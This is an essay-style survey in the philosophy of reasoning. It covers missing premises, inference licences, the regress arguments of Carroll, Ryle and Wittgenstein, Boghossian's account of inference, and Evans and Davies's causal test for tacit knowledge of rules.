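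Hitchcock nevertheless says that an arguer uses the argument's assumption to draw the conclusion, even when unaware of it. This is hard to accept in his own example, where the arguer concludes that you are a socialist. An opponent may fairly challenge the arguer to defend the absurd principle that the argument assumes or give up the argument. But that principle does not explain how the arguer came to think that you are a socialist.

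Don Levi, in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, makes a similar complaint about the argument "Benny confessed, so he is guilty." One could complete it mechanically by adding that anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty, but Levi objects that "no one is this foolish". He imagines a lawyer, Douglas, who hears that Benny, a colleague with an intellectual disability, has confessed to a rape, and at once believes it. Douglas never wanted the firm to hire Benny, and he tends to side with the police. Levi thinks these biases can explain the belief without any reasoning on Douglas's part. He blames the idea that a premise is missing on logicians' habit of rewriting what people say as premises followed by a conclusion.

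This seems too sweeping, since people sometimes reason from premises they leave out, as in the case of Doreius. But it is a useful warning that something may lead a person from one belief to another without being a premise. Trudy Govier raises a related worry about charity in *The Problem of Missing Premises*. An analyst who keeps improving an argument may end up with one that is clear and convincing but no longer the arguer's. Govier tried completing two short steps in a passage about common sense in Voltaire's time, and found they would take seven or more extra premises. It is hard to believe the writers had left all of these unstated.

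In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) tested whether a language model could supply the premises an argument needs. They gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and asked it for one, two or three statements leading from the first to the second. Other software translated all the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver program checked whether the claim followed. On 250 arguments from a standard collection, the solver found that the claim followed in 27.6% of cases with no added premise, 29.2% with the premise the collection gave as correct, 48.0% with one statement from the model, and 56.0% with three.

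The model had seen the claim before it wrote anything, so it could fit its statements to that claim. The software also treats phrases with similar meanings as the same, which helps explain how a claim could "follow" with nothing added. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) reports that the earlier method could not choose between the right premise and a wrong one in 86.7% of 444 arguments from the same collection. A fairly small neural network that judges directly whether one text follows from another chose correctly in 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Neither experiment tested whether the people who first made the arguments had the "right" premise in mind.

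### Premises and inference licences

Hitchcock's main objection to the idea that arguments have missing premises comes from the experience of reasoning. He once concluded that a house in a nearby city would be easy to find because it was just off the main road. He was not aware of leaving anything out, and he invites readers to check a recent inference of their own. Aristotle's explanation, that speakers omit what their audience can supply, makes no sense here because Hitchcock was reasoning to himself.

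He concludes that in general no premise is missing. In his view, logicians wrongly supposed that a conclusion can follow definitely from premises only if it follows *logically*, by virtue of words such as "all", "not" and "if". A conclusion can also follow because of what the other words mean or what the world is like, which is called material consequence. "Doreius has won at the Olympics, so Doreius has won a crowned contest" is a good inference as it stands, because nobody could win at the Olympics without winning a crowned contest, and this would still be so if other athletes had won.

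On this view, "Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest" is an inference licence. The speaker draws the conclusion *from* the fact about Doreius and *in accordance with* the licence. The speaker can leave the licence unstated without omitting a premise, just as they can leave out the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together yield "Q". Logicians do not ask people to add that rule to their premises, and Lewis Carroll showed that anyone who tried to add every such rule would never finish.

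Hitchcock finds the idea in several earlier philosophers. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce distinguished the "leading principles" that people reason in accordance with from the premises they reason from. In 1950, Gilbert Ryle discussed the argument "Today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday." He denied that "If today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday" is one of its premises, and called it the principle by which someone draws the conclusion. Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1953 that there are material rules of inference as well as formal ones, and that they determine the meaning of descriptive words. A child who will not infer "tomorrow is Tuesday" from "today is Monday" has not fully learned what "Monday" means.

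Stephen Toulmin gave the idea its most widely used form in 1958. He used *data* for the facts an arguer cites and *warrant* for the principle that permits the step from those facts to the claim. In the argument about the heron, "this is a heron" is the datum and "herons have feathers" is the warrant. Toulmin noted that most warrants are substantive, as this one is, rather than true by definition. If someone challenges a warrant, the arguer can support it with further facts, which Toulmin called its *backing*.

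Treating the principle as a licence makes criticism simpler, because the critic can look for a parallel argument with true premises and a false conclusion, as with the Dalkon Shield, without first working out the exact principle. But this approach does not settle whether the arguer holds the principle, because a person can reason "in accordance with" a licence merely by conforming to it. Hitchcock's test for whether a conclusion follows deals with forms of argument and their counterexamples, so it would give the same result whether the argument came from a parrot or a person.

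### Assumptions that nobody notices

The obvious reply to Hitchcock's objection is the one Leibniz gave to Locke, that a premise can be in the mind without the person being aware of it. Hitchcock's observation is good evidence that he did not deliberately leave out a premise about houses and main roads, but it is not good evidence that he lacked such a belief or reasoned without it.

He could answer that people normally know their premises, since they reason from them. That is true of the speaker who mentions Doreius. If someone had asked Hitchcock why being near the main road helped, he would probably have said at once that such houses are easy to find. But, as with the horse dealer's customer, that answer would not show whether he had believed it all along.

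In *What is an Assumption?*, Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) suggest that an unnoticed assumption is a limit on thinking. In their example, someone boiling an egg assumes that it will not explode, and also that it will not turn into a wombat or a crow. The list is endless, so she cannot have stored each item separately. On their account, she fails to consider that the egg might become a wombat. Ennis had instead described a used assumption as a mental event or state, which suggests that it is a statement stored in the head.

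They support this with a fairly informal experiment from 1967. Two groups of 15 students tried to connect nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines drawn without lifting the pen. Most people fail at first because they keep the lines inside the square. After a minute, the experimenter told one group that a false assumption was preventing them from solving the puzzle. All but two students in each group eventually solved it, and the groups' average times were almost identical.

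Delin and colleagues take this to suggest that the students had no list of assumptions to look through. But the result would be much the same if "the lines must stay inside the square" were stored in a form they could not consult, as Chomsky supposed the rules of grammar to be. The argument from the egg is stronger, though it applies best to possibilities nobody has had a reason to consider. Someone who has argued about drug laws for years and always compares drugs in the same way is much more likely to have a lasting principle about drugs than a cook is to have one about wombats.

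## Why not every rule of reasoning can be a stated premise

Hitchcock thinks that the principle behind an inference is usually a licence and not a missing premise. For some principles, a stronger argument is that nobody could reason at all if every rule of reasoning had to be a premise. The classic version is a comic dialogue by the Oxford mathematician Lewis Carroll. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein later gave similar arguments about intelligent action and about following instructions.

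### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- **A:** Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

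1. The Tortoise does not yet accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it agrees as soon as he has written C down with the other premises.
2. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C. But it could still doubt D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D as well.
3. The Tortoise then asks for E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

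If $P_1$ is A and $P_2$ is B, every later premise has the form

$$P_{n+1}: \quad (P_1 \land P_2 \land \dots \land P_n) \rightarrow Z.$$

Some months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

Every line in the notebook is true, and Z already followed from A and B alone. Achilles' mistake is to think that adding another line could replace the Tortoise's reasoning. To get from A, B and C to Z, the Tortoise still has to reason by *modus ponens*, the rule that permits the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Achilles could write that rule down too, but the Tortoise would then need a way of getting from the longer list to Z.

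The argument proves that in any inference, the reasoner must use at least one rule that is not among the premises to reach the conclusion. The reasoner can still state any particular rule as a premise, as long as they use some other rule that is not one.

Carroll drew no moral from the dialogue and ended it with two puns. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody published a reply in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before.

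### Ryle and the instruction manual

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that acting intelligently means considering a proposition about how to act and then applying it. On this view, a good cook runs through a recipe in her head and then cooks by it.

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, a proposition about how to do it.
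2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it well or badly. A chess player may think of a sound maxim at quite the wrong moment.
3. So the person must first consider a second proposition, about how to consider the first one.
4. The second proposition calls for a third, and so on, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives an everyday version of the argument. Someone assembling something from printed instructions needs to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill required instructions, using the instructions would require more instructions. Hertzberg concludes that people must be able to use at least some skills without them.

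Ryle's own summary was that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that by "knowing that" he meant the *considering* of truths, so his argument does not show that skill involves no knowledge of facts. It shows that a separate act of considering cannot precede every intelligent act, which is compatible with a lasting state, such as Chomsky's internalised grammar, that affects what people do without their considering anything.

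### Wittgenstein's pupil

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series "add 2". The pupil continues it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he thought this was how he was meant to go on. The teacher can restate the rule, perhaps as "always write the next number but one", but the pupil may take those words in an unexpected way too. Wittgenstein turns this into a general argument in sections 198 to 201.

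1. Suppose that a rule guides someone only after they have interpreted it, which means replacing one expression of the rule with another.
2. The new expression is also a set of words or signs, and people can take it in more than one way.
3. So it guides them only after they have interpreted it as well.
4. However many interpretations they add, none settles what to write after 1000.

Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. (Saul Kripke found a further problem in these passages, about what could make it true that the pupil is following one rule rather than another.)

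Wittgenstein's argument resembles Ryle's so closely that Waights Hickman, in *Practical Knowledge and Linguistic Competence*, calls it the blueprint for Ryle's, although Ryle's lecture was published first. She thinks Wittgenstein was objecting to the idea that knowing a rule consists in having a representation of it in mind, which the person must then work out how to apply. He did not object to the idea that people know rules.

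### What a disposition could do for Leibniz

The regress affects Leibniz's comparison with suppressed premises when he extends it to rules of inference, but not when the premises are ordinary ones, such as the belief that Olympic victors win crowns.

Suppose the customer hears the horse dealer contradict himself and concludes that one of the dealer's statements is false. If the customer's suppressed premise is that the same thing cannot both be and not be, he has to apply this general principle to a particular horse. If the rule for applying general principles to particular cases is another suppressed premise, he needs a further rule to apply that one, and so on. Leibniz can therefore count the principle of contradiction as a premise, but not the whole of the customer's "natural logic".

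A follower of Leibniz could reply that the remaining rules are dispositions, which is how Leibniz described unnoticed knowledge. A disposition is not another line in the notebook. If the customer tends to reject one of any two statements that contradict each other, he can go straight from the dealer's words to his conclusion without having to apply that tendency.

People can also follow a rule before anyone has put it into words. Marion and Okada suggest that when Aristotle set out the rules of the syllogism, he may have been making explicit what people already did in formal debates.

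This reply stops the regress, but a tendency cannot justify a conclusion as a premise can. A wine glass has a tendency to break when dropped, but it does not hold a principle about breaking. The customer's tendency to object to contradictions must differ from the glass's in some way if it is to count as his having a principle.

The regress arguments do not supply the difference, or tell us which principle the customer has. They prove that each inference uses *some* rule that is not among its premises. It does not follow that a single rule is at work in all of them, any more than all trains must leave from the same platform because each leaves from some platform. If $U(r,i)$ means that a reasoner uses rule $r$ as an unstated rule in inference $i$, then

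$$\forall i\,\exists r\;U(r,i) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \exists r\,\forall i\;U(r,i).$$

The customer may therefore object to different contradictions for different reasons.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Inference is more than a tendency for one thought to cause another. In an example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She believes that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and she concludes that the streets are wet. Her first two beliefs cause the third, but that is not enough to make this an inference. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) describes a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" routinely causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, though he does not infer the second thought from the first.

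Boghossian thinks the depressive fails to meet what he calls the Taking Condition, under which a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. The condition also explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person cannot see this without the long proof.

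"Taking" is hard to explain. It might be a belief that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet, which is Achilles' premise C. If the person has to reason from this belief, the regress starts again. If it stays in the background, Boghossian has to distinguish background beliefs from premises. A conclusion rests on its premises and not on background beliefs, but "resting on" is what he is trying to explain.

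He therefore prefers to say that a person takes the premises to support the conclusion by following a rule, such as modus ponens. His best evidence that the rule is general comes from unfamiliar cases. Suppose someone is told that if $x$ is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, then $x$ has no Cauchy surface, and that $x$ is a Malament–Hogarth space-time. She can infer that $x$ has no Cauchy surface even if she hardly knows what the terms mean, and she surely did not learn this inference separately from the one about rain. Berko's adults gave similar evidence when they said "gutches".

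Following a rule seems to require inference. A person who follows the rule "answer at once any email that calls for an answer" notices that such an email has arrived and concludes that she must answer it now. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can do either. Boghossian considers whether automatic, unconscious processes could carry out the inference, but objects that reasoning would then happen in a person rather than be something she does. In the end he leans towards accepting rule-following as basic, something nobody can explain in simpler terms. He may be right, but this conclusion does not help us tell a person who follows a rule from one who merely conforms to it.

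Boghossian was more hopeful six years later. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he argues that people can see by intuition that certain premises support a conclusion, so they need no earlier inference. They can then act on what they see without a further inference. For example, a tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and she does not have to reason from this intention when the ball arrives.

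Boghossian adds that the taking is tacit in quick, everyday inferences. He compares it with the way people learn explicit steps for operating a phone and later carry them out while thinking about something else. But phone users, like the singer in Leibniz's example, once knew the steps explicitly, so their case is poor evidence that a child who has never formulated a rule of inference has a tacit grasp of one. Boghossian also excludes the "inferences" of computers, because we do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning. But a machine that is not responsible for its reasoning could still contain a rule that it uses.

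### Acting in a way that seems right

In *Comments on Boghossian* (2012), John Broome says he thinks Boghossian gave up on dispositions too soon. For Broome, following a rule means acting on a disposition both to do something and for doing it to seem right. Seeming right involves recognising that one could be mistaken and that it would make sense to check, but it need not be a feeling. A person who answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57 can check the answer, but a person who picks 125 at random has nothing to check, and presumably neither does Boghossian's depressive.

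This version doesn't require an extra premise or consulting the rule, so the regress does not arise. But it seems to make mistakes impossible, because if a person's own dispositions set the standard, whatever seems right to her will be right. In *Responses*, Broome (2016) answers with the example of adding a long column of numbers. Someone may get a total that seems right, then add the column again and get a different one. By her own rule, the right total is the one she would keep getting if she repeated the sum several times. On this view, a pupil who consistently adds 4 after 1000 follows his own rule correctly, though not the teacher's.

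The account fits the children who told Berko with some conviction "one tass, two tass". If they were open to checking their answer, they were following a rule, even though it was not the adults' rule and they could not have stated it. It is less clear which general rule they were following. Philip Pettit, in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, objects that Broome does not answer the problem Kripke found in Wittgenstein.

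Broome allows that a disposition to reason from certain premises to a conclusion may itself count as an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion. He admits that the reasoner may not be disposed to assert this implication when asked, as believers typically are. He also denies that this belief is what makes the process reasoning, just as having two legs is not what gives human beings the right to vote. If he is right, a reasoner may well have an implicit belief about what follows from what, but the belief is a by-product of her reasoning and does not control it.

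### Inferring without knowing why

A more radical response is to abandon the Taking Condition. Wright (2012) recommends this in a comment on Boghossian's paper. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference.

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel describes a case in which you are waiting in line at the post office and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, her expressions and the way she handles the packages, but you could not say which of these led you to the thought, or give any generalisation that connects them with kindness. Siegel counts this as an inference because your belief is only as good as your grounds for it. For example, if the clerk handles every package gently out of habit, her gentleness is a poor reason to think her kind.

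Defenders of the Taking Condition could say that you tacitly take these features to show kindness. Siegel replies with a dilemma. If you have only the vague thought that *something* about the clerk shows that she is kind, then the particular features, not the vague thought, explain your conclusion. If you instead have a specific thought about those features that you cannot become aware of, that would fit the case, but Siegel finds it hard to say what the hidden thought adds to the fact that you responded to the features.

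She proposes instead that inference is a distinctive way of responding to information, different from moving between thoughts because they rhyme or because "salt" makes you think of "pepper". She does not define this response further, so her account, like Boghossian's first one, leaves something basic unexplained. But she shows that skilled and fairly reliable judgement need not involve a hidden principle. You may judge a hundred clerks sensibly without having any generalisation about kindness, tacit or explicit. Someone who says you have one must show that it explains something that your responses to tones of voice and packages do not.

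### Knowledge that nobody consults

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended almost the opposite view in a 2001 reply to Ryle, arguing that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. As Czarnecki summarises their account in *Knowledge-How*, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of moving, that it is a way to swim.

Ryle's regress seems to rule out making every rule of reasoning a stated premise. Stanley and Williamson's reconstruction of it, quoted in Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005), needs two assumptions: that doing something requires knowing how to do it, and that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating a proposition. The first is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest their food without knowing how. Seminar notes titled *Stanley and Williamson* explain why this restriction matters. If contemplating a proposition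 is not an intentional action, it requires no know-how, and the regress stops. If it is an intentional action, the second assumption is false, because people constantly use what they know without contemplating it.

Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, take an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet. When he leaves a room, he turns the knob and pushes the door. He is using his knowledge that this will open it, but he does so automatically, without formulating the proposition aloud or in his head. This is a good answer to Ryle's regress, which concerned propositions that a person has to consider before acting. Ginet could easily have stated this proposition, whereas many swimmers could describe their movements only by pointing or showing. Stanley and Williamson accept that such knowledge may be impossible to express in general terms, but they think it is still knowledge of a fact.

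The standard objection, which Stanley and Williamson associate with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that experts cope with situations that nothing they have learned describes. A skilled surgeon adjusts to a surprising complication better than a novice who has read all the same journals. They answer that a skill is a disposition to *gain* knowledge that suits the situation. For example, a good conversationalist knows at one moment that she should speak and at the next that she should stop.

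Their answer explains the surgeon well, but it no longer requires her to have any general rule, and the same is true of a speaker forming plurals. On this account, an adult who says "gutches" knows at that moment that this is the right form. From one word to the next, she keeps a disposition to gain such knowledge, and many different things inside her could give her that disposition. Waights Hickman also thinks that know-how is knowledge of facts, but she holds that it consists in knowing general rules and methods, which a person typically cannot put into words. She would say that the speaker knows the plural rule itself. Both accounts predict "gutches", and on both the speaker says it without consulting anything first.

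## Tacit knowledge as a shared cause inside the reasoner

When an adult says "gutches" without consulting a rule, a single internal cause may be producing all her plurals of that kind, or she may have many separate habits that happen to follow the same pattern. She would sound the same either way. In the 1980s the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies worked out what could distinguish the two cases, because they wanted to make sense of the idea that speakers have internalised a grammar.

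Chomsky had introduced that idea in 1965 as obvious. People constantly understand sentences they have never encountered, so they cannot have learned them one at a time. But he also warned that a grammar is not a model of a speaker, and that a separate theory must explain how speakers use their knowledge when they talk. This leaves it unclear what in the speaker would make one grammar correct rather than an equivalent one.

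Quine accepted that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, but he asked what evidence could show which parts they use. Suppose one grammar divides "Nancy likes Ben" into "Nancy" and "likes Ben", and another divides it into "Nancy likes" and "Ben". Quine objected that a linguist could not settle the matter by asking English speakers which division is the real one, because she does not understand the question any better than they do. She is still looking for a test of which divisions are "real".

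He did suggest that better evidence might come from how speakers are willing to transform a sentence, or which inferences they accept from it. For example, English speakers say "Nancy likes Ben and so does Ruth", where "does" stands in for "likes Ben", and that is some reason to treat "likes Ben" as a unit. But a defender of the other grammar can add a rule for "so does", and then the two grammars fit the same behaviour again. More sentences of this kind make the rival grammars longer without showing which one a speaker has.

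### Syst and List

Evans and Davies looked instead at how people gain and lose their abilities. Davies's example is about reading aloud. Suppose that every written word has three letters, with five possible letters in each position, and that each letter always has the same sound. The first letter might be B, D, F, K or P, the second A, E, I, O or U, and the third G, L, M, N or T. That makes

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$$

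strings. A teacher could set out the correct pronunciations in 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 letter-sound rules, such as the rule that B has the sound it has in "big". Or she could list 125 separate pronunciations.

Davies imagines two readers, Syst and List. Syst has 15 internal states, one for each letter, and three of them work together whenever Syst reads a string. List has 125 internal states, one for each string. Both pronounce every string correctly, so both conform to the 15 rules. But Syst's state for B helps produce the pronunciation of all $5 \times 5 = 25$ strings that begin with B, whereas each of List's states helps produce the pronunciation of only one string.

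Let $C(s,w)$ mean that internal state $s$ helps to cause a reader's pronunciation of string $w$, and let $w$ range over the 25 strings with B. Then it is true of both readers that

$$\forall w\,\exists s\;C(s,w),$$

but only of Syst that

$$\exists s\,\forall w\;C(s,w).$$

Evans and Davies require more for tacit knowledge than the regress arguments could establish. On their account, someone has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state helps to cause all the transitions that the rule covers. The test for a common cause is whether damaging or changing one state affects all those transitions together.

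Evans described this as a disposition, in what he called a full-blooded sense. In a thinner sense, List also has a disposition to begin with a b sound when shown a B, because it always does so. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that for Evans a disposition is an underlying state that produces the pattern of behaviour. List has no such state for B. Davies went on to require that the causes inside a speaker mirror the structure of the theory that describes her. In a theory with 15 rules, working out 25 of the pronunciations requires the rule for B, and one state in Syst helps cause the same 25.

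### Learning, loss and correction

Syst and List behave alike only as long as nothing changes. Syst could learn the whole system from five strings that together contain every letter once, such as BAG, DEL, FIM, KON and PUT, provided it can tell which sound belongs to which letter. It could then read the other 120 strings without further help, whereas List could read only the five it was taught.

An injury would also affect them differently. If Syst loses the state for B, it can no longer read any of the 25 strings with B, but it can still read the other 100. List can lose BIG and keep BAG. List could also lose exactly the 25 strings with B, but random damage would be extremely unlikely to do this, because there are about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose 25 strings out of 125.

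Or suppose a teacher tells Syst and List that BAG is really pronounced "vag". Syst would change its state for B and so begin all 25 strings with a v, while List would change only its entry for BAG.

These patterns can also identify readers who are like neither Syst nor List. A third reader might have 25 states for the combinations of first and second letters, and five more for the last letters. This reader would also read all 125 strings correctly.

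| | Syst | Third reader | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 15 | 30 | 125 |
| Fewest strings needed to learn the whole system | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Strings lost with the state used for the B in BAG | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Strings that change when BAG becomes "vag" | 25 | 5 | 1 |

Anyone can observe the effects of lessons, injuries and corrections, so these effects are the kind of evidence Quine wanted. Evans and Davies keep the causal part of Quine's definition of guiding and drop the requirement to state the rule.

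How a person learned is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence about what they do now. Syst might have learned to read from 15 rules and since memorised all 125 strings, in which case it now reads the way List does. Only a later loss or correction would reveal the change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with training wheels, which a child needs to learn to cycle and then discards.

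Brain injuries provide some evidence about how people read. Some patients can still read familiar words aloud but not made-up ones, while others can read made-up words but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". The usual explanation is that the first group have lost their letter-sound rules and the second group have lost their memory of how particular words sound. If so, ordinary readers of English are partly like Syst and partly like List. But an injury that damages every rule at once doesn't show whether the patient had one state for each letter. Psychologists can't remove a single rule from a healthy person to find out, so they have had to rely on less direct methods, such as teaching people artificial grammars.

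Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle such questions. Wright disagrees, because scientists would have to use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which brain tissue to count as one state. He is probably right that this evidence would have to come first, but studying the brain might still add something. If two abilities had always failed together by chance, a scientist might discover that they depended on separate tissue.

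The example of Syst and List also shows that a quicker way of finding unstated rules fails. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1968 that if the best machine simulation of someone's behavior works by following certain instructions, the person tacitly knows those instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that like effects have like causes. List does not know the 15 letter-sound rules, even tacitly, yet a machine that used them would simulate List perfectly, and most engineers would prefer it to a machine with 125 entries.

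### A shared cause that has nothing to do with the rule

A shared cause is not enough for tacit knowledge. A calculator relies on its battery for every sum, much as Leibniz's walker relies on her tendons, but having a battery doesn't amount to knowing arithmetic.

Davies saw the problem and made up a harder case, using a language that Evans had invented. The language has ten names and ten predicates, such as "is bald" and "is happy", and each sentence combines one name with one predicate, which makes 100 sentences. In Davies's case, a speaker's memory is only a list of what each sentence means, stored in a grid with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. One nutrient feeds each row and another feeds each column, and a cell that misses either of its nutrients loses its contents. If the nutrient for John's row runs out, she can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about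 him. Someone who had forgotten whom "John" stood for would lose the same ten sentences.

The essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) explains Davies's diagnosis that the nutrient is not sensitive to the information in the cells. It would keep the row alive just as well if the cells contained telephone numbers. A shared cause must therefore produce its effects through the information the rule expresses. Seeing what changes when a speaker is corrected helps to check whether it does. If she learns that one sentence about John is really about Harry, she will change one cell, and the nutrient will not change the other nine.

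The same essay gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Davies does not fully explain what makes a state carry information, and someone might invent another nutrient story in which corrections also spread. But it is hard to see how that story would work. To carry the correction to the other nine cells, a mechanism would have to find the part of each entry that concerns John and replace it with Harry, while leaving "is bald" and "is happy" alone. It would then be treating the name as a separate item with its own meaning, which is what the rule requires.

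Evidence from correction also helps distinguish between two similar theories of Evans's language. One has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for what combining a name with a predicate does. The other has 20 because it builds this last point into the axiom for each predicate, as in "a name followed by 'is bald' makes a true sentence if the person named is bald". Wright noticed that Evans credited speakers with 20 states while discussing the theory with 21 axioms. Davies asked in the title of his 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference can matter.

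It can, if the language changes in the right way. Suppose people start using these sentences ironically, so that "John is bald" means that he is not. Someone who hears this done only with "is bald" might reverse all 100 sentences, which suggests a separate state for combining names with predicates. If she reverses only the ten sentences about baldness, she seems to have a way of combining built into each predicate. (She might also have concluded that "bald" had changed its meaning, so one such correction would not prove much.)

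Wright's main objection is that none of this requires a theory with rules. One could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add claims about the brain, for example that a single state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "John". This would describe the same causes without crediting her with any knowledge about the name. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, defends Davies and argues that Wright's alternative already depends on the idea that the theory should mirror the causes of the speaker's understanding.

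The objection looks less troublesome in the case of reading. Someone could describe Syst with a list of 125 pronunciations and 15 claims about shared causes. But one state helps produce the right sounds for BAG, BEL and BIM, and explaining how it does so requires saying what it contributes to each. It contributes a b sound at the beginning when the first letter is B, which is the rule Wright's description was supposed to leave out.

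### The queen that comes out early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was true and useful, since an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "get the queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) suggests several ways this could happen, and they give different results on the common cause test.

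The program might consider its pieces in order of value, starting with the pawns, and move on to a more valuable piece only when it has found no good move with the less valuable ones. Suppose it counts a move as good only if the move is aggressive, a standard its designer chose with the later stages of the game in mind. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so the program rejects its pawn, knight and bishop moves and reaches the queen much too soon.

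Lowering the standard for aggression would probably stop all the early queen moves together, so they do have a shared cause. But it would also change which pawn moves the program accepted and how it played in the middle of the game. The program may well contain a rule that covers everything the standard affects, but that rule would be something like "reject moves that are not aggressive enough", which doesn't mention queens.

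Another possibility is that the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and strong opponents exploit them until bringing out the queen is the only way to save a knight. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early is then the opponent's goal. In this case, the early queen moves may have no shared cause inside the program. If a programmer repaired one of the tactics, the queen would still come out early in games where the opponent exploited another.

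The program has no rule about its queen in either case, although the designer's remark predicts its play equally well in both. Dennett was content to describe a system by whatever beliefs and goals make its behaviour predictable, which is reasonable for someone about to play against the program. Someone who wants to repair it needs to know which of Cummins's explanations is correct, because the code contains no such rule to change.

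### Stored rules and built-in rules

The program might instead contain an instruction to bring out the queen if it is early in the game. Deleting that one line would stop all the early queen moves and change nothing else, so the rule passes the common cause test. Cummins still denies that the program believes it should bring out its queen. He says it merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". He contrasts this with the program's record of where the pieces are, which it can use as a premise when working out a move.

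Davies makes a related distinction between rules that a system stores and rules built into its mechanism. Syst might have a box of 15 cards, each with a letter and its sound, and look up three of them for every string. Or it might instead have 15 small circuits, one of which responds to a B by supplying the b sound. Tearing up a card or cutting the matching circuit would have the same effect on Syst's reading, and on Davies's account, Syst has tacit knowledge of the rule in both cases. But Davies doubted that many neural networks had a separate mechanism for each rule.

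Because of Carroll's regress, some rules must be built in. If Syst uses cards, something other than a card must find the right ones and put the three sounds in order. Evans and Davies's account of tacit knowledge allows for this, whereas an account that required every rule to be a sentence stored in the head could not.

Cummins shows what difference storing something makes with the example of a repairer whose appliance will not start. An expert may have a rule that goes straight from the problem to an action:

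> If it does not start, find out whether it is plugged in.

A beginner is more likely to have a belief:

> If it is not plugged in, it will not start.

The beginner has to work out from this belief that he should look at the plug, so he is slower than the expert and makes different mistakes. But he can also use the belief for other purposes, such as inferring that he should unplug the blender to prevent a child from starting it. The expert's rule doesn't help with that, although a real expert would have the belief too.

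### Why such states may not be beliefs

Stephen Stich argued in 1978 that the states behind our use of grammar are cut off from our beliefs in much the same way. He called them subdoxastic, meaning that they lie below belief and help to produce it. His example involved a rule of grammar whose truth would prove Chomsky wrong, but a bet makes the same point. Suppose a woman knows her friend has bet that English plurals add a syllable after hissing and buzzing sounds. If she believed this rule, she would conclude at once that her friend had won. The state that makes her say "gutches" does not lead her to this conclusion, so she has to try out a few words and listen to what she says.

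Evans reached the same view by comparing people with rats. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid it. We may say loosely that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but avoiding the food is all it can do with this belief. A person who really believes the food is poisonous may refuse it, warn her family, serve it to an enemy, or eat a little every day in the hope of becoming immune, depending on what else she believes and wants.

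Tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule is more like the rat's state. It helps a person speak and understand, and does nothing else. Wright adds that we cannot even imagine a desire that would lead her to use it for something else. The woman with the friend also need not have the concept of a hissing sound, although a linguist needs it to describe her state. Evans concluded that tacit knowledge is not a kind of belief, and Davies agreed that its content does not consist of concepts the person has.

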